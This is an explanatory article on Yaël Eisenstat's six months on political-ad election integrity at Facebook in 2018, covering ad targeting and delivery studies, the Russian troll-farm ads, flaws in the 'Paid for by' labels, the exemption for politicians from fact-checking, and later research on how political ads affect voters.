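# Yaël Eisenstat at Facebook: six months on election integrity for political ads, and what followed

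## Political advertising at Facebook in 2018 and the job Eisenstat was offered

Yaël Eisenstat is an American technology policy specialist and a former CIA officer. She worked at Facebook (the company renamed itself Meta in 2021) on election integrity for political advertising for just under six months, from June to November 2018. In the industry, "integrity" means efforts to stop people abusing a platform through fraud, fake accounts or election interference. Since 2019 she has argued publicly that the way Facebook makes its money conflicts with protecting elections, and much of her argument concerns the systems that determine who sees which ad.

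### How a political ad reached a user

A political ad is a paid message about a candidate, an election or, under Facebook's US rules, certain public issues. Facebook had different teams and rules for organic content, meaning posts that people and pages publish without paying to spread them.

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides the life of an ad into two phases. In the first, the buyer supplies the ad, a budget and an objective, such as reaching the most viewers or getting the most clicks. The buyer also chooses who may see the ad, which is called targeting. Buyers could target people by age, place, interests or traits that Facebook had inferred, such as "Likely engagement with US political content (Conservative)". They could also upload a list of names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matched against its accounts.

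Campaigns could target very small groups of voters this way. Damon McCoy of New York University pointed to Beto O'Rourke's Senate campaign in Texas, which ran separate ads for different counties with detailed voting instructions (Knox, 2018). US law set no minimum audience size. Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer until 2018, said in a September 2018 interview, published as Frontline's *Alex Stamos*, that a campaign could legally aim a message at a single person if the tools allowed it. He wanted Congress to set a minimum.

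In the second phase, delivery, Facebook chooses which users in the target group see the ad. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among all the ads whose target groups include that user. Most buyers set a budget and let Facebook bid for them. Besides the bid, Facebook weighs its own estimate of how likely the user is to respond and a quality score based on things like how often people hide the ad. The company told advertisers that it "subsidize[s]" relevant ads, so an ad with a good predicted response can beat one with a higher bid. Few budgets cover everyone in the target group. As *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains, Facebook therefore picks a subset, considering both the buyer's goal and its own goals, such as keeping people on the platform longer.

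In 2019, Ali and colleagues measured this effect by buying ads for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump from the same account, at the same time, and aiming both at users whom Facebook had classed as conservative. A thousand showings cost $10.98 for the Trump ad and $15.39 for the Sanders ad, so $100 would buy about 9,100 showings for Trump and 6,500 for Sanders. On the first day, the Trump ad reached 7,588 people and the Sanders ad 4,772. A neutral ad urging people to vote cost $12.65 per thousand showings with the conservative audience. With a liberal audience, the Sanders ad had the advantage.

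To test whether the skew arose only because conservatives ignored the Sanders ad and the system learned from that, the researchers made three ads that looked identical to users. Each linked to a page the researchers controlled. The pages showed Facebook's software a copy of the Trump site, the Sanders site or a voting information site, but sent every person who clicked to the same voting information page. The skew appeared again, so at least part of it came from Facebook's prediction about the content rather than from anything users did.

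These experiments were small, with about $13,700 of advertising in all, and the skew disappeared when the researchers targeted people who had donated to campaigns. The researchers also could not observe real campaigns' ads. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European elections, limited to those that buyers had not aimed at one sex. The study adjusted for content, age targeting and country, and found that men's lead over women among viewers was 6.2 percentage points larger for populist parties' ads than for other parties' ads. This is a correlation, and party choices that the model misses could explain part of it, but the skew is in the same direction as in the experiments.

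In 2018 a campaign had little chance of noticing any of this, because Facebook gave ad buyers a breakdown of their audience by age, gender and region, but not by political leaning.

### The Russian ads

The abuse that Facebook was trying to prevent in 2018 had mostly exploited targeting. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked "troll farm" in St Petersburg, employed people to pose online as American activists. On 10 May 2018 Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee released the ads that Facebook had traced to the agency. According to their *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*, there were 3,519 ads, and more than 11.4 million Americans had seen at least one.

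The agency spent very little on its ads. Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2018), in *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, counted 3,517 ads, 1,867 of them created in 2016, and put the average cost at $34.50. The total was roughly $120,000 over more than two years, which the agency paid in roubles. Yet people clicked on the ads at about ten times the usual rate for Facebook advertising. The agency had picked its audiences through interests such as "Black Consciousness movement" and "Chicano movement", which stood in for ethnicity. It also experimented with different audiences. Jalonick (2018), in *House Democrats release more than 3,500 Facebook ads created by Russians*, describes an ad about "bad" refugees that got five clicks from people interested in immigration or conservatism, and 163 when the agency aimed it at people interested in Syria, the Republican Party or politics.

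The purpose of the ads is still debatable. Dutt, Deb and Ferrara (2018), in *Senator, We Sell Ads*, concluded from the timing and promotion of the campaigns that the aim was to sow division rather than to sway the election. Kim (2018), in *Beware*, disagreed, reasoning that if the agency had only wanted division, it would have courted both extremes about equally. But 205 of the 234 events it promoted were aimed at nonwhite liberals or likely Clinton voters. She also found that on 1 November 2016 the agency created an ad reading "Black girl magic!" for users interested in Martin Luther King, Malcolm X or African-American history. On election day it created another ad for the same group, which read "Boycott the election. Don't go to vote."

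Kim's sequence would also explain why the agency ran harmless ads, since they could gather an audience for later. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Democrats release Facebook ads linked to Russian troll factory* (2018) found most of the files innocuous and could not easily see how they might have moved a vote. Kim's evidence concerns whom the agency addressed and when, but does not show that anyone stayed at home. The agency also created 1,033 of the ads in 2017, after the election, by the count of Ribeiro and colleagues.

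The ads were also the smaller part of the operation, so a team that dealt only with advertising would have covered a fraction of it. The agency's pages published some 80,000 organic posts, which reached more than 126 million Americans.

### What Facebook had built by mid-2018

Facebook announced in October 2017 that only advertisers it had authorised could run electoral ads. In April 2018 it extended the rule to ads on political issues. Goldman and Himel (2018), announcing the change in *Making Ads and Pages More Transparent*, conceded that the company had been slow to spot foreign interference in 2016.

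Authorisation was a check on identity and location. Rob Leathern of the ads team described the process on a March press call (transcript in Facebook, 2018). A buyer submitted a government ID and a US postal address. Facebook then mailed that address a code that only the buyer's account could use, and the buyer declared which candidate, organisation or business the ads were for. These steps were a real obstacle for someone in St Petersburg paying in roubles, but less of one for an American front group. When a reporter raised political committees with misleading names, Facebook answered that watchdogs and journalists could look them up in the new archive.

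Deciding which ads counted as political was harder. Many of the Russian ads had named no candidate, so a rule limited to candidates would have missed them. Harbath and Satterfield (2018) explain in *Hard Questions* that Facebook listed 20 issues, including abortion, guns and immigration, and applied the rule to ads that took a position on one of them. An immigration lawyer could advertise without a label unless the ad also called for immigration reform. Facebook planned to hire 3,000 to 4,000 more people to review ads, and expected to miss some political ads and wrongly flag others that weren't political.

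On 24 May 2018, Facebook began enforcing a rule that every US political ad carry a "Paid for by" label. It also began keeping these ads in a searchable public archive for seven years (Leathern, 2018, *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*). The archive held more than a million ads by September 2018, and Facebook renamed it the Ad Library in 2019.

For each ad, the archive gave ranges for the amount spent and the number of showings, along with the age, gender and location of the people who had seen it. It did not show how the advertiser had targeted the ad. A reporter asked about this on launch day, and Leathern replied, in Facebook's *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (2018), that the audience an ad had reached was a better guide to its impact than the buyer's intent. He had a point, but an outsider who saw that an ad had gone mostly to older men could not tell whether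 the campaign had targeted them or Facebook's delivery system had selected them.

ProPublica, which ran its own tool for collecting ads, also regularly found political ads that were missing from the archive. The spending ranges were so wide that Laura Edelson, then a doctoral student at New York University, could only estimate that political spending in one week of October 2018 was between $6.5 million and $38 million. The seven-year retention period has now ended for ads from that season. They began to leave the library in May 2025, so the public can no longer use it to look up the political ads that ran during Eisenstat's months at the company.

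None of these measures tested whether an ad was true. Facebook did have a general rule against deceptive or misleading ads, and Steve Satterfield of the policy staff said on the launch-day call that the rule covered political ads too. How far it covered politicians became a public dispute in 2019.

### Who did what

Responsibility for elections was spread across the company. On the March call, different people represented security, election products, work on false stories in the News Feed (the stream of posts users see when they open Facebook) and ads. The News Feed side included the fact-checking programme, under which Facebook cut a story's future views by more than 80% on average once outside fact-checkers rated it false. The policy staff, whose lead on elections was Katie Harbath, wrote the definition of a political ad and dealt with parties and governments. According to the trade publication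 AdExchanger, business integrity, the division that policed advertising, had the ad transparency tools.

Eisenstat later described the same arrangement, with one person on policy, another on the News Feed and herself in business integrity, and said that the advertising side was "completely siloed" from the rest. But in Facebook's *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections* (2018), Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran its elections work, called election protection one of the company's biggest cross-team efforts and announced a war room with staff from every team. Both accounts could be true, since a war room for the last weeks of a campaign need not change which team is responsible for which problem the rest of the year. None of the four people Facebook put forward on that September press call came from the ads side, which may be significant, though such calls are a poor guide to how a company runs.

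### The offer

Eisenstat left government in 2013 after 13 years as a CIA officer, a diplomat in Kenya and a national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden. By about 2015 she had come to think the breakdown of civil discourse in the United States was a greater danger than the threats she had worked on abroad, and she began to write about it and speak at technology conferences. Asked on a podcast whether Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was to blame, she said he had not set out to destroy democracy, but she wondered who helped him make decisions and suspected that nobody with her background did.

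The details of her hiring come only from Eisenstat, who gave them to Lizzie O'Leary of Slate in the 2019 interview *A Former Facebook Insider on Why It's So Hard*. Facebook had first interviewed her for a different job, and during those interviews someone asked whether the company should ban political advertising altogether. She answered that a ban would probably be the easiest course, since she assumed that political ads brought in little money compared with other kinds. In 2019 a Facebook policy executive confirmed this, putting political ads at 0.5 per cent of revenue (New Statesman, 2019). But she opposed a ban because, she said, incumbents already have access to the media, especially in countries with more dictatorial governments, and smaller parties would lose one of the few ways they have to be heard.

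Before Eisenstat joined Facebook, she and the company already agreed that political ads should not be banned, for much the same reasons. Harbath and Satterfield wrote in May 2018 that a ban would favor incumbents and well-funded candidates, because online ads cost less than television or print.

Facebook made its final offer in April 2018, on a day when Zuckerberg was testifying before Congress. Eisenstat watched the whole hearing and noticed how often he named elections around the world as a top priority. She says Facebook called her one minute after it ended. As Head of Global Elections Integrity Operations, she would build and lead a new team. She had already told her interviewers, "Don't hire me if you don't mean it," and they had agreed to her request to observe for a few months before recommending anything.

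Eisenstat says she did not expect to change the company but felt she could not turn the job down. She says the recruiter had not made clear that the job covered only political advertising. She had wanted to study political discourse across the whole platform, including organic posts, and find out why the Russians had been able to exploit it so easily. She started in June, and on her second day her manager told her that her title would change.

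## Six months inside Facebook, June to November 2018

Eisenstat spent her first day at Facebook in orientation. The next day, from headquarters in Menlo Park, California, she met her new manager, who was elsewhere, by video call. The manager said Eisenstat's title would now be "manager" and reopened the question of her duties.

Eisenstat told O'Leary that nobody could claim she had made enough mistakes by day two to deserve a demotion. So the trouble probably began with the offer. The recruiter, who had also left the limits of the job unclear, may have promised more than the business integrity division meant to give. Eisenstat was more critical, saying that Facebook liked to tell the public how many people with backgrounds like hers it had hired, but "hiring us and empowering us are two different things."

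Eisenstat says Facebook never let her hire the team it had promised her and kept her out of meetings on political ads before the November midterms. She did travel to India with Facebook's researchers and work with several offices on a plan to police ads about voting. If all of this is right, she could study problems and propose remedies but had little part in deciding on them.

Most descriptions of Yaël Eisenstat still use the title she says she lost. Her website gives her role at Facebook as head of global elections integrity for political ads, a title she held for about a day by her own account. In *How to combat online voter suppression*, a June 2020 article for Brookings, she goes further and says she was "serving as the head" while the company prepared for the midterms. She also refers to "my team" in that article, and the Berggruen Institute's *Yael Eisenstat* page describes her as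 heading a new team. She may mean colleagues already at Facebook who worked with her, which would fit with her never being allowed to hire anyone. Still, a reader who sees her described as Facebook's former head of election integrity will assume she had more authority than she says she had.

### The question about fact-checking ads

Early in the job, Eisenstat asked in an internal discussion group, which Facebook called a tribe, why the company couldn't use outside fact-checkers for ads. Fact-checkers were already rating some unpaid posts in the News Feed. She reasoned that many users, especially outside the United States, could not tell an ad from an ordinary post.

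Engineers and project managers replied with ideas for how it might work, but her superiors showed no interest. "Higher ups were silent," she wrote in a 2019 tweet.

She explained why ads worried her in an NPR interview, Michigan Public's *Ex-Facebook employee says company has known about disinformation problem for years* (2021). She said Facebook was taking money for these messages, adding labels that made them look more credible, and giving politicians the tools to send different messages to different groups of voters. In 2019 she had been more careful. She stressed then that she had asked why Facebook could not check ads, without saying that it should, and she doubted that she wanted the company to be the arbiter of truth. By 2021 she was saying that Facebook had pushed her out for ideas like these. In both accounts, she says that she asked, the engineers answered and the people above them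 did not.

Silence on an internal thread is weak evidence of what senior managers thought, since they might have rejected the idea or never read it. Eisenstat gave an explanation in an October 2021 PBS interview, which Nawaz, Norris and Holmes published as *Facebook's leadership had no appetite to fact-check political ads, combat disinformation*. She said she had not realised in 2018 that people at the top had already decided not to fact-check President Trump, because they wanted to keep their power with the incumbent.

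The Washington Post's reporting gives this some support. In a 2020 investigation, syndicated by NDTV as *Mark Zuckerberg Wanted To Sanction Trump, Then Facebook Did This*, the Post traced an informal allowance for political speech to December 2015, when Facebook's leaders left up a Trump video calling for a ban on Muslims entering the country. Facebook did not announce its broad exemption for politicians until September 2019. An unwritten understanding in 2018 is therefore plausible, but the Post does not report a decision about fact-checking from that year. A decision to spare the president also would not explain why Facebook left everyone else's ads unchecked.

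At least one top executive took an interest in the problem. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer until March 2019, said he had worked there on a system in which an independent panel would judge whether political ads were accurate, and he thought it turned out "a pretty good system" (Fortune, 2019). If that work was under way in 2018, Eisenstat may not have known about it, and her claim that there was "zero appetite" above the engineers and project managers is too strong. But Facebook had not adopted such a panel by the time Cox spoke, so the practical result was much as she describes.

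### The plan to scan ads for false voting information

Her proposal on voter suppression got further. In 2018 Facebook was under pressure from a civil rights audit to define online voter suppression. Eisenstat wrote in her Brookings article that nobody at the company was scanning ads for misinformation about voting. She and colleagues in several offices proposed scanning political ads for false information about voting procedures. She thought a mix of software and human reviewers could catch wrong dates, places and procedures. It was much harder to write rules for messages that spread distrust by alleging fraud or a rigged election.

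The plan set off "a fierce debate", and Facebook rejected it. Opponents wanted more data on how common voter suppression was on the platform and asked whether a solution would scale globally. Eisenstat replied that every election has its own local problems, so waiting for a solution that fitted all of them meant never acting. She also argued that even one ad with false voting information could be extremely damaging to both the election and Facebook, which would have profited from the ad.

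Asking for data was reasonable, but if Facebook was not scanning its ads, it had no obvious way to get good data without something like the scan Eisenstat was proposing. There was some evidence from 2016. Fatemeh Khatibloo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had collected ads meant to discourage voting, including some that falsely said polling places had moved. In Fortune's *Despite crackdown on election interference, Facebook must do more, experts say* (2019), she described many of them as narrowly targeted by place or demographic group. Her collection shows that such ads existed, but not how common they were.

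The plan would also have missed some of the worst material, such as the Russian ad that told users interested in African-American history to "Boycott the election." The ad gave no false date or place, so a scan for wrong voting instructions would not have caught it. Khatibloo had a similar worry about Facebook's approach in 2019. She thought it focused on a narrow set of tactics because software could detect them.

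Facebook's own account of these months is more favourable. In a conference talk, *Preventing Abuse on Facebook During the 2018 US Midterm Elections*, Woodford, Lee and Chakrabarti (2019) of its civic engagement staff promised a look at "new systems to combat voter suppression in real-time". This need not contradict Eisenstat, since the talk's summary does not say that those systems covered ads, and she had complained that the advertising side was cut off from the rest of the company's election work. On the September 2018 press call, too, Facebook pointed mainly to progress outside advertising. It had blocked or removed almost 1.3 billion fake accounts between October and March, and it cited a Stanford study in which interactions with fake news sites had fallen by more than half since the 2016 election. For ads, it cited greater transparency.

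In the Brookings article, Eisenstat says the objections seemed at the time to be "typical tech company operational priorities". In her 2021 interviews she put more weight on politics. She may have understood the company better by then, but the debate as she describes it included no political argument, and people who run a service in more than a hundred countries do worry about scale.

### Far-right ads and the Washington office

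Eisenstat's most serious allegation is that staff in Facebook's Washington office were lenient on rule-breaking ads from the far right when disputes over them went to appeal. Checking this would require a record of the appeals showing who placed each ad, which rule it broke and who made the final decision, and no such record is public.

Other former employees have described similar behaviour elsewhere in the company. The Post's investigation drew on internal documents and more than a dozen current and former employees, many of them anonymous. According to these people, Facebook's security team identified dozens of pages that had spread false news in December 2016. Senior leaders in Washington opposed closing them at once because this would disproportionately affect conservatives. Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global policy and the company's most prominent Republican, was one of those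 leaders. A year later, Kaplan asked whether a planned change to the News Feed would hurt right-leaning publishers more than others. The data showed that it would, because those publishers were posting more content that broke the rules, and he won changes to soften the effect.

*How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), another Post report syndicated in the Anchorage Daily News, found that the same sensitivities had influenced the company's advertising policies for the 2020 election. Neither report describes the appeals Eisenstat was involved in.

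The Post's investigation describes only one decision about specific ads, and it went the other way. In June 2020, an initial review found that Trump campaign ads with Nazi symbolism did not break Facebook's rules. Senior executives argued that leaving them up would look like pandering to the president, and the company removed them. But thousands of employees had by then denounced Facebook's handling of a Trump post, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company treated little-known advertisers in 2018.

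### Three considerations

Eisenstat says three considerations guided every major decision at Facebook: the company should answer criticism without accepting any responsibility that might threaten its legal immunity, avoid angering people in power, and adopt only measures that would scale to every country.

The immunity comes from Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. It is hard to test whether fear of losing that immunity drove decisions about ads. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so Facebook would not have lost the protection just by checking ads. The company already used fact-checkers for organic posts. Its lawyers could still have worried that Congress would narrow the law if Facebook began to behave like a publisher.

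There is better evidence for the second. David Thiel, a Facebook security engineer, resigned in March 2020 after colleagues refused to remove a post by Brazil's president about indigenous people. He told the Post that Facebook valued favour with the powerful above almost every other concern.

Eisenstat's own example is India. She told Nawaz and colleagues that during her 2018 trip there, people showed the Facebook team evidence of troll farms, fake engagement and spreading hatred, and begged the company to act. The researchers came back with recommendations. She says Facebook failed to enforce some of its own rules in India partly to protect its relationship with the ruling party. She witnessed the warnings, but her claim about the motive relies on internal documents that another former employee leaked in 2021, many of which concern 2019 and later.

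The third consideration matches what opponents said about her voting plan, but it does not describe every major decision. Facebook had designed its authorisation system around American issues and US addresses, and could repeat the method elsewhere only by doing new work for each country. Something similar was true of Eisenstat's plan.

### A hundred false senators

While Eisenstat was still at the company, VICE News reporters tested whether the "Paid for by" labels on political ads were accurate. In their first test, in October 2018, Facebook approved labels naming Vice President Mike Pence, the Democratic Party chairman Tom Perez and the Islamic State group, but refused one naming Hillary Clinton. The reporters had copied text from the Russian ads of 2016. Facebook said it should not have approved the ads, but that only the false labels broke its rules, not the text, according to Privacy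 International's *Vice finds holes in Facebook's "Paid for" disclosure for political advertising*.

In a second, more systematic test, VICE News reporters set up ten empty pages, some under names like "Ninja Turtles PAC", and applied for labels in the name of every sitting US senator (*We posed as 100 senators to run ads on Facebook*, 2018). Facebook approved all 100, typically within a few minutes, but rejected an application in the name of "Mark Zuckerberg".

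Axios' *Facebook fails to verify political advertisers' identities* (2018) covered the results on 30 October, a week before the midterms. Facebook admitted that it should not have approved any of the 100. Leathern, of the ads team, replied that the company could not do this alone, and that a public archive of the ads let regulators and watchdogs hold advertisers to account. However, false names in the archive would have misled the watchdogs too.

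Authorisation, which also required the last four digits of a Social Security number, gave Facebook a record of the person behind the account. But Facebook did not reliably check the name that person typed into the label, which was the only name voters would see. VICE never bought or ran any of the ads, so the test cannot show whether a later review would have caught them. Several of the senators objected in a letter to Zuckerberg on 2 November, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2018), that Facebook's new tools let users deliberately misidentify who had placed an ad.

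The test is independent evidence that the advertising side had serious gaps just before the election. Eisenstat's own division, business integrity, was responsible for the labels, and one of its product managers had promoted them in a company video the week before. If labels made ads look more credible, as she argued, a false label would give an ad unearned credibility. In 2020 she was still asking for proof that the name on a label matched the authorised advertiser. The test does not show whether her managers sidelined her.

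### Leaving

Eisenstat wrote in 2020 that the dispute over the voting plan had left her "further convinced" that she would not be empowered to do the job. She left in November 2018. She told WIRED in 2019 that she could not explain why Facebook had hired her and then sidelined her. Two years later, in the interview with Michigan Public, she made the firmer claim that the company had pushed her out for her ideas.

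Facebook gave WIRED its statement through Katie Harbath, its public lead on elections, who was not a neutral witness. Her teams also helped politicians and governments use Facebook, according to Georgetown University's *Katie Harbath*. She had been the first Republican in the Washington office, whose staff Eisenstat was accusing of leniency. Harbath left in 2021 and joined a group advising lawmakers on more guardrails for social media, according to an article reposted by the speakers' agency WWSG, but her change of message does not confirm Eisenstat's account of 2018.

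No former colleague appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed that account, although other people were involved in the meetings, the internal thread and the debate over voting ads. For now the details depend on Eisenstat's word. In her favour, she also speaks well of some of the people and work at Facebook. She praised her colleagues to O'Leary and gave the company credit for hunting down fake pages and coordinated deception. In 2020 she wrote that it had gone "a long way" towards solving the Russian problem of 2016.

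Eisenstat was also telling the story before the public fight over politicians' ads made it topical in autumn 2019. She gave an early version in a podcast interview on 26 June 2019, the Center for Humane Technology's *With Great Power Comes… No Responsibility?* (2019).

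## The 2019 op-ed and the dispute over false political ads

Eisenstat reached a much larger audience on 4 November 2019, when the Washington Post published her op-ed about Facebook. By then the company was about six weeks into a public fight over whether politicians could lie in its ads.

### The exemption for politicians

In September 2019 Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told an audience in Washington that Facebook did not send politicians' posts or ads to its outside fact-checkers. He compared the company's job to preparing a tennis court and said it should not pick up a racket and play. In the published version, *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (2019), he added that the exemption had been on the company's website for over a year.

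If so, Facebook had a written exemption by September 2018, while Eisenstat was still there. This supports her later claim that the company had already made up its mind about fact-checking, although the rule covered all politicians, not just President Trump. Oddly, by her account, nobody pointed her to it.

Clegg said that Facebook would still reject politicians' ads containing links, videos or photos that fact-checkers had already debunked. Facebook still allowed the ad that made the policy notorious, in which the Trump campaign accused Joe Biden of using the vice presidency to influence policy in Ukraine for the benefit of his son's business dealings. Fortune (2020) called the accusation unfounded. Clegg's wording may not have covered a new video that repeated an old claim.

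In interviews for CJR's *On Facebook, disinformation, and existential threats* (2019), Alex Hern of the Guardian said that Facebook's refusal to reject false political ads was as political an act as refusing to accept them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that Facebook now held politicians to looser rules than ordinary users, who had less power.

Zuckerberg defended the policy at Georgetown University on 17 October. In the transcript, Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019), he argued that voters should see for themselves what politicians say, and that a private company should not censor politicians in a democracy. He made exceptions for incitement to violence and for voter suppression. He had considered dropping political ads but thought a ban would favour incumbents. He was also unsure which ads a ban should cover, because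 Facebook carried many more ads about issues than about elections. If it banned only candidates' ads, everyone except the candidates could advertise in a political debate.

The worry about private censorship is reasonable, since a company that rules on a candidate's claims shortly before a vote has real power over the result. Zuckerberg's legal precedent, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, was weaker. In that case, the Supreme Court overturned a libel judgment that an Alabama police commissioner had won over a newspaper ad containing errors. The decision limited what courts could punish, but it did not oblige the newspaper to accept false ads or discourage it from checking them.

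### Eisenstat's argument

Eisenstat agreed with Zuckerberg more than the headlines suggested, and like him she opposed a ban. In her interview with O'Leary in late October, she had doubts about Facebook judging truth even in the case of the Biden ad, and was not completely sure whether it should have run. She thought fact-checking was an important question for society, but also "a distraction" from what made the business model dangerous.

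Her argument starts with how Facebook earns money. Advertisers pay for attention, so the company measures success by engagement, meaning clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. The longer people stay, the more Facebook learns about them and the more precisely it can help advertisers reach them. Eisenstat thinks this is harmful because software designed to increase engagement favours outrageous material, which holds people's attention. She also thinks personal data allow advertisers to make different claims to different people, until voters no longer share a set of facts to argue about. She told O'Leary that the prospect of showing two billion people two billion versions of the truth was "really terrifying".

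If Eisenstat is right, a rule against false ads would not remove the cause of the problem. Campaigns could still tell each group something different without lying, and Facebook's software would still promote whatever held people's attention. She called the company's piecemeal responses "whack-a-mole".

Eisenstat said she assumed that the most salacious content also did best among political ads, but she had no data. She replied to the free-speech defence that Facebook already chooses what each person sees, so it is not a neutral place where people simply speak. That is true, but newspaper editors also choose what their readers see, and they can still believe that politicians' words should reach the public uncorrected.

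The op-ed made the same case more sharply. According to Business Insider, Eisenstat wrote that Facebook profits partly by amplifying lies and selling dangerous targeting tools. She wanted the company to suspend political ads until it could be more open about targeting, and lawmakers to regulate the platforms' incentives. She also wrote that she had met resistance from higher up and that someone had accused her of "creating confusion". Her tweet had described only silence. Facebook did not immediately comment.

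The call for a suspension is in tension with her opposition to a ban, because a suspension would have hurt the same small parties and challengers for as long as it lasted.

Targeting was also the issue on which Facebook seemed most likely to compromise. On the day the op-ed appeared, Zuckerberg met ten civil rights groups at his home. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook's political ads policy comes under more scrutiny* (2019) relayed reports that he would not change his position on false ads for now, but was open to banning microtargeting, which means using people's data to aim ads at narrow groups.

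Eisenstat later took a harder line on fact-checking. In a 2021 Daily Beast article, *Believe Me, Mark Zuckerberg Isn't Going to Police Himself*, she counted the exemption for politicians among Facebook's most dangerous decisions about elections. Writing after Trump supporters had stormed the Capitol, she blamed the exemption, and the tools Facebook gave politicians to spread and target their claims, for helping false stories about the election take hold.

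### Money, and two insiders

Zuckerberg denied that Facebook ran these ads for the money. He told investors on 30 October 2019 that the $5 billion fine Facebook had just received from the Federal Trade Commission was more than ten times what politicians' ads brought in, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg still won't ban 'political' ads from Facebook* (2019). Even by the Ad Library's total, which Ali and colleagues put at over $907 million worldwide between May 2018 and late 2019, political ads made up roughly 1 per cent of revenue.

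A desire for political money is therefore a poor explanation of the policy, but Eisenstat never offered that explanation. Her complaint was about the rest of Facebook's business. Jason Kint, who heads a trade group of online publishers, told Fortune that nearly all of Facebook's $70 billion in revenue relied on surveillance and microtargeting. Kint had an interest in saying this, because publishers compete with Facebook for advertising. Still, we can't infer from the small share of political ads whether Facebook would resist limits on targeting in general.

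Andrew Bosworth, who had worked on advertising at Facebook during the 2016 election, offered an awkward defence in a 2,500-word memo he posted for colleagues on 30 December 2019. The New York Times soon obtained it. BuzzFeed News' *A Facebook Executive Said The Platform Is Responsible For Trump's Election* quotes his view that Trump won because he ran the best digital ad campaign Bosworth had ever seen. Bosworth dismissed the other explanations, including Russia, misinformation and Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data.

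He also denied that the campaign had been "saying different things to different people", as quoted in *Facebook Exec Warns* (2020), from the conservative site NewsBusters. Yet Axios' *Facebook executive argues digital ads got Trump elected* (2020) reported that he praised the campaign for using Facebook's tools to show each person the right "creative", meaning the ad itself. He may have meant that only the presentation varied. But Ali and colleagues cite an account of the Trump campaign's "major voter suppression operations", aimed at young women and black voters. These would have carried a very different message from the one its supporters saw.

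Bosworth called himself a committed liberal and accepted that unchanged policies might help Trump win again, but he still thought Facebook must never use its tools to change the outcome. This is a better argument than the one about revenue, because rewriting the company's rules to defeat a candidate would be worse than running his ads. The memo also helps Eisenstat's case, because if Bosworth was right, Facebook's ordinary advertising tools did more to decide the 2016 election than the abuses the company had spent three years fighting.

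Chris Cox, Facebook's former chief product officer, took a position between hers and Zuckerberg's. Four days after the op-ed, he told a conference that Facebook should keep political ads but check them for accuracy, preferably through the kind of independent panel he had worked on. According to *Former Facebook Exec Criticizes Policies That Let Politicians Lie in Ads* (Abril, 2019), he also wanted the company to investigate microtargeting, because he thought political claims should be made in the open. He complained that the Ad Library did not show which version of an ad had gone to which group. Cox agreed with much of a letter in which Facebook employees had asked Zuckerberg to restrict political targeting and hold political ads to the same standard of accuracy as other ads. He did not propose changing how Facebook made its money.

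### What the studies found

Ali and colleagues published their tests of ad delivery a month after the op-ed. They compared what the Trump and Sanders ads cost and also measured who saw them. They uploaded lists of registered voters in North Carolina, arranged so that Facebook's regional breakdown of viewers would reveal the viewers' party. The ads had the same lists, budget and timing, but the audience was about 69 per cent Democratic for the Sanders ad, 39 per cent for the Trump ad and 47 per cent for a neutral ad about voting.

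This supports Eisenstat's claim that new ad rules can leave the cause in place. Ellen Weintraub, who chaired the Federal Election Commission, wanted platforms to limit narrow targeting so that a broad public could hear political claims and answer them. Google announced such limits soon afterwards. Ali and colleagues warned that when an advertiser targets a broader group, Facebook's software may have more influence over who in that group sees the ad. However, the skews they measured tended to be smaller with audiences above 10,000 daily users, so broader targeting might still help. They tested whether ads matched viewers' politics, not whether the ads were true, so their results do not show that a false ad spreads further than an accurate one.

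The best evidence on what political ads do to voters came in March 2026, when Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election*. For six weeks before the vote, Meta replaced all political ads in some users' feeds with other ads. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the political ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or visitors to their websites. Meta employees were among the authors, but the lead academics controlled the text and Meta could not block publication.

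Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, views of Trump or turnout. Removing only the list-targeted ads had no detectable effect either, which is fairly direct evidence against Eisenstat's fear of custom targeting. Voters saw different ads, as she said, but mostly from the party they already supported. About 46 per cent of the presidential ads asked for donations, and 26 per cent tried to persuade.

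The precision of the turnout finding depends on the data used. With participants' own reports, Allcott and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than about 0.7 percentage points (the paper prints 0.0069, apparently a slip in the units). With official voting records, turnout among people who saw the ads could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.2 points lower to 1.3 points higher. They also could not rule out that $1,000 of ads won up to 30 net votes, five times an earlier estimate for television. Bosworth could therefore still be right that a good ad campaign can change the result of a close election.

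The experiment covered the end of a race in which most people had already made up their minds, and it left ordinary posts in place. Removing ads for six weeks cannot test Eisenstat's broader claim that years of chasing engagement have divided society.

Young Mie Kim, who had earlier studied the audiences for the Russian ads and was one of Allcott's co-authors, got a different result for 2016. For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026), Kim, Dahlke and colleagues matched official voting records to volunteers who had installed software that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the election. They weighted the people who had not seen voter suppression ads to resemble those who had, on 35 characteristics including past voting. Turnout was 65.9 per cent among those who had seen suppression ads and 67.8 per cent among those who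 had not.

The ads went disproportionately to nonwhite people in mostly nonwhite counties of swing states. The estimated drop in that group was about 17 points, though the small numbers make this imprecise.

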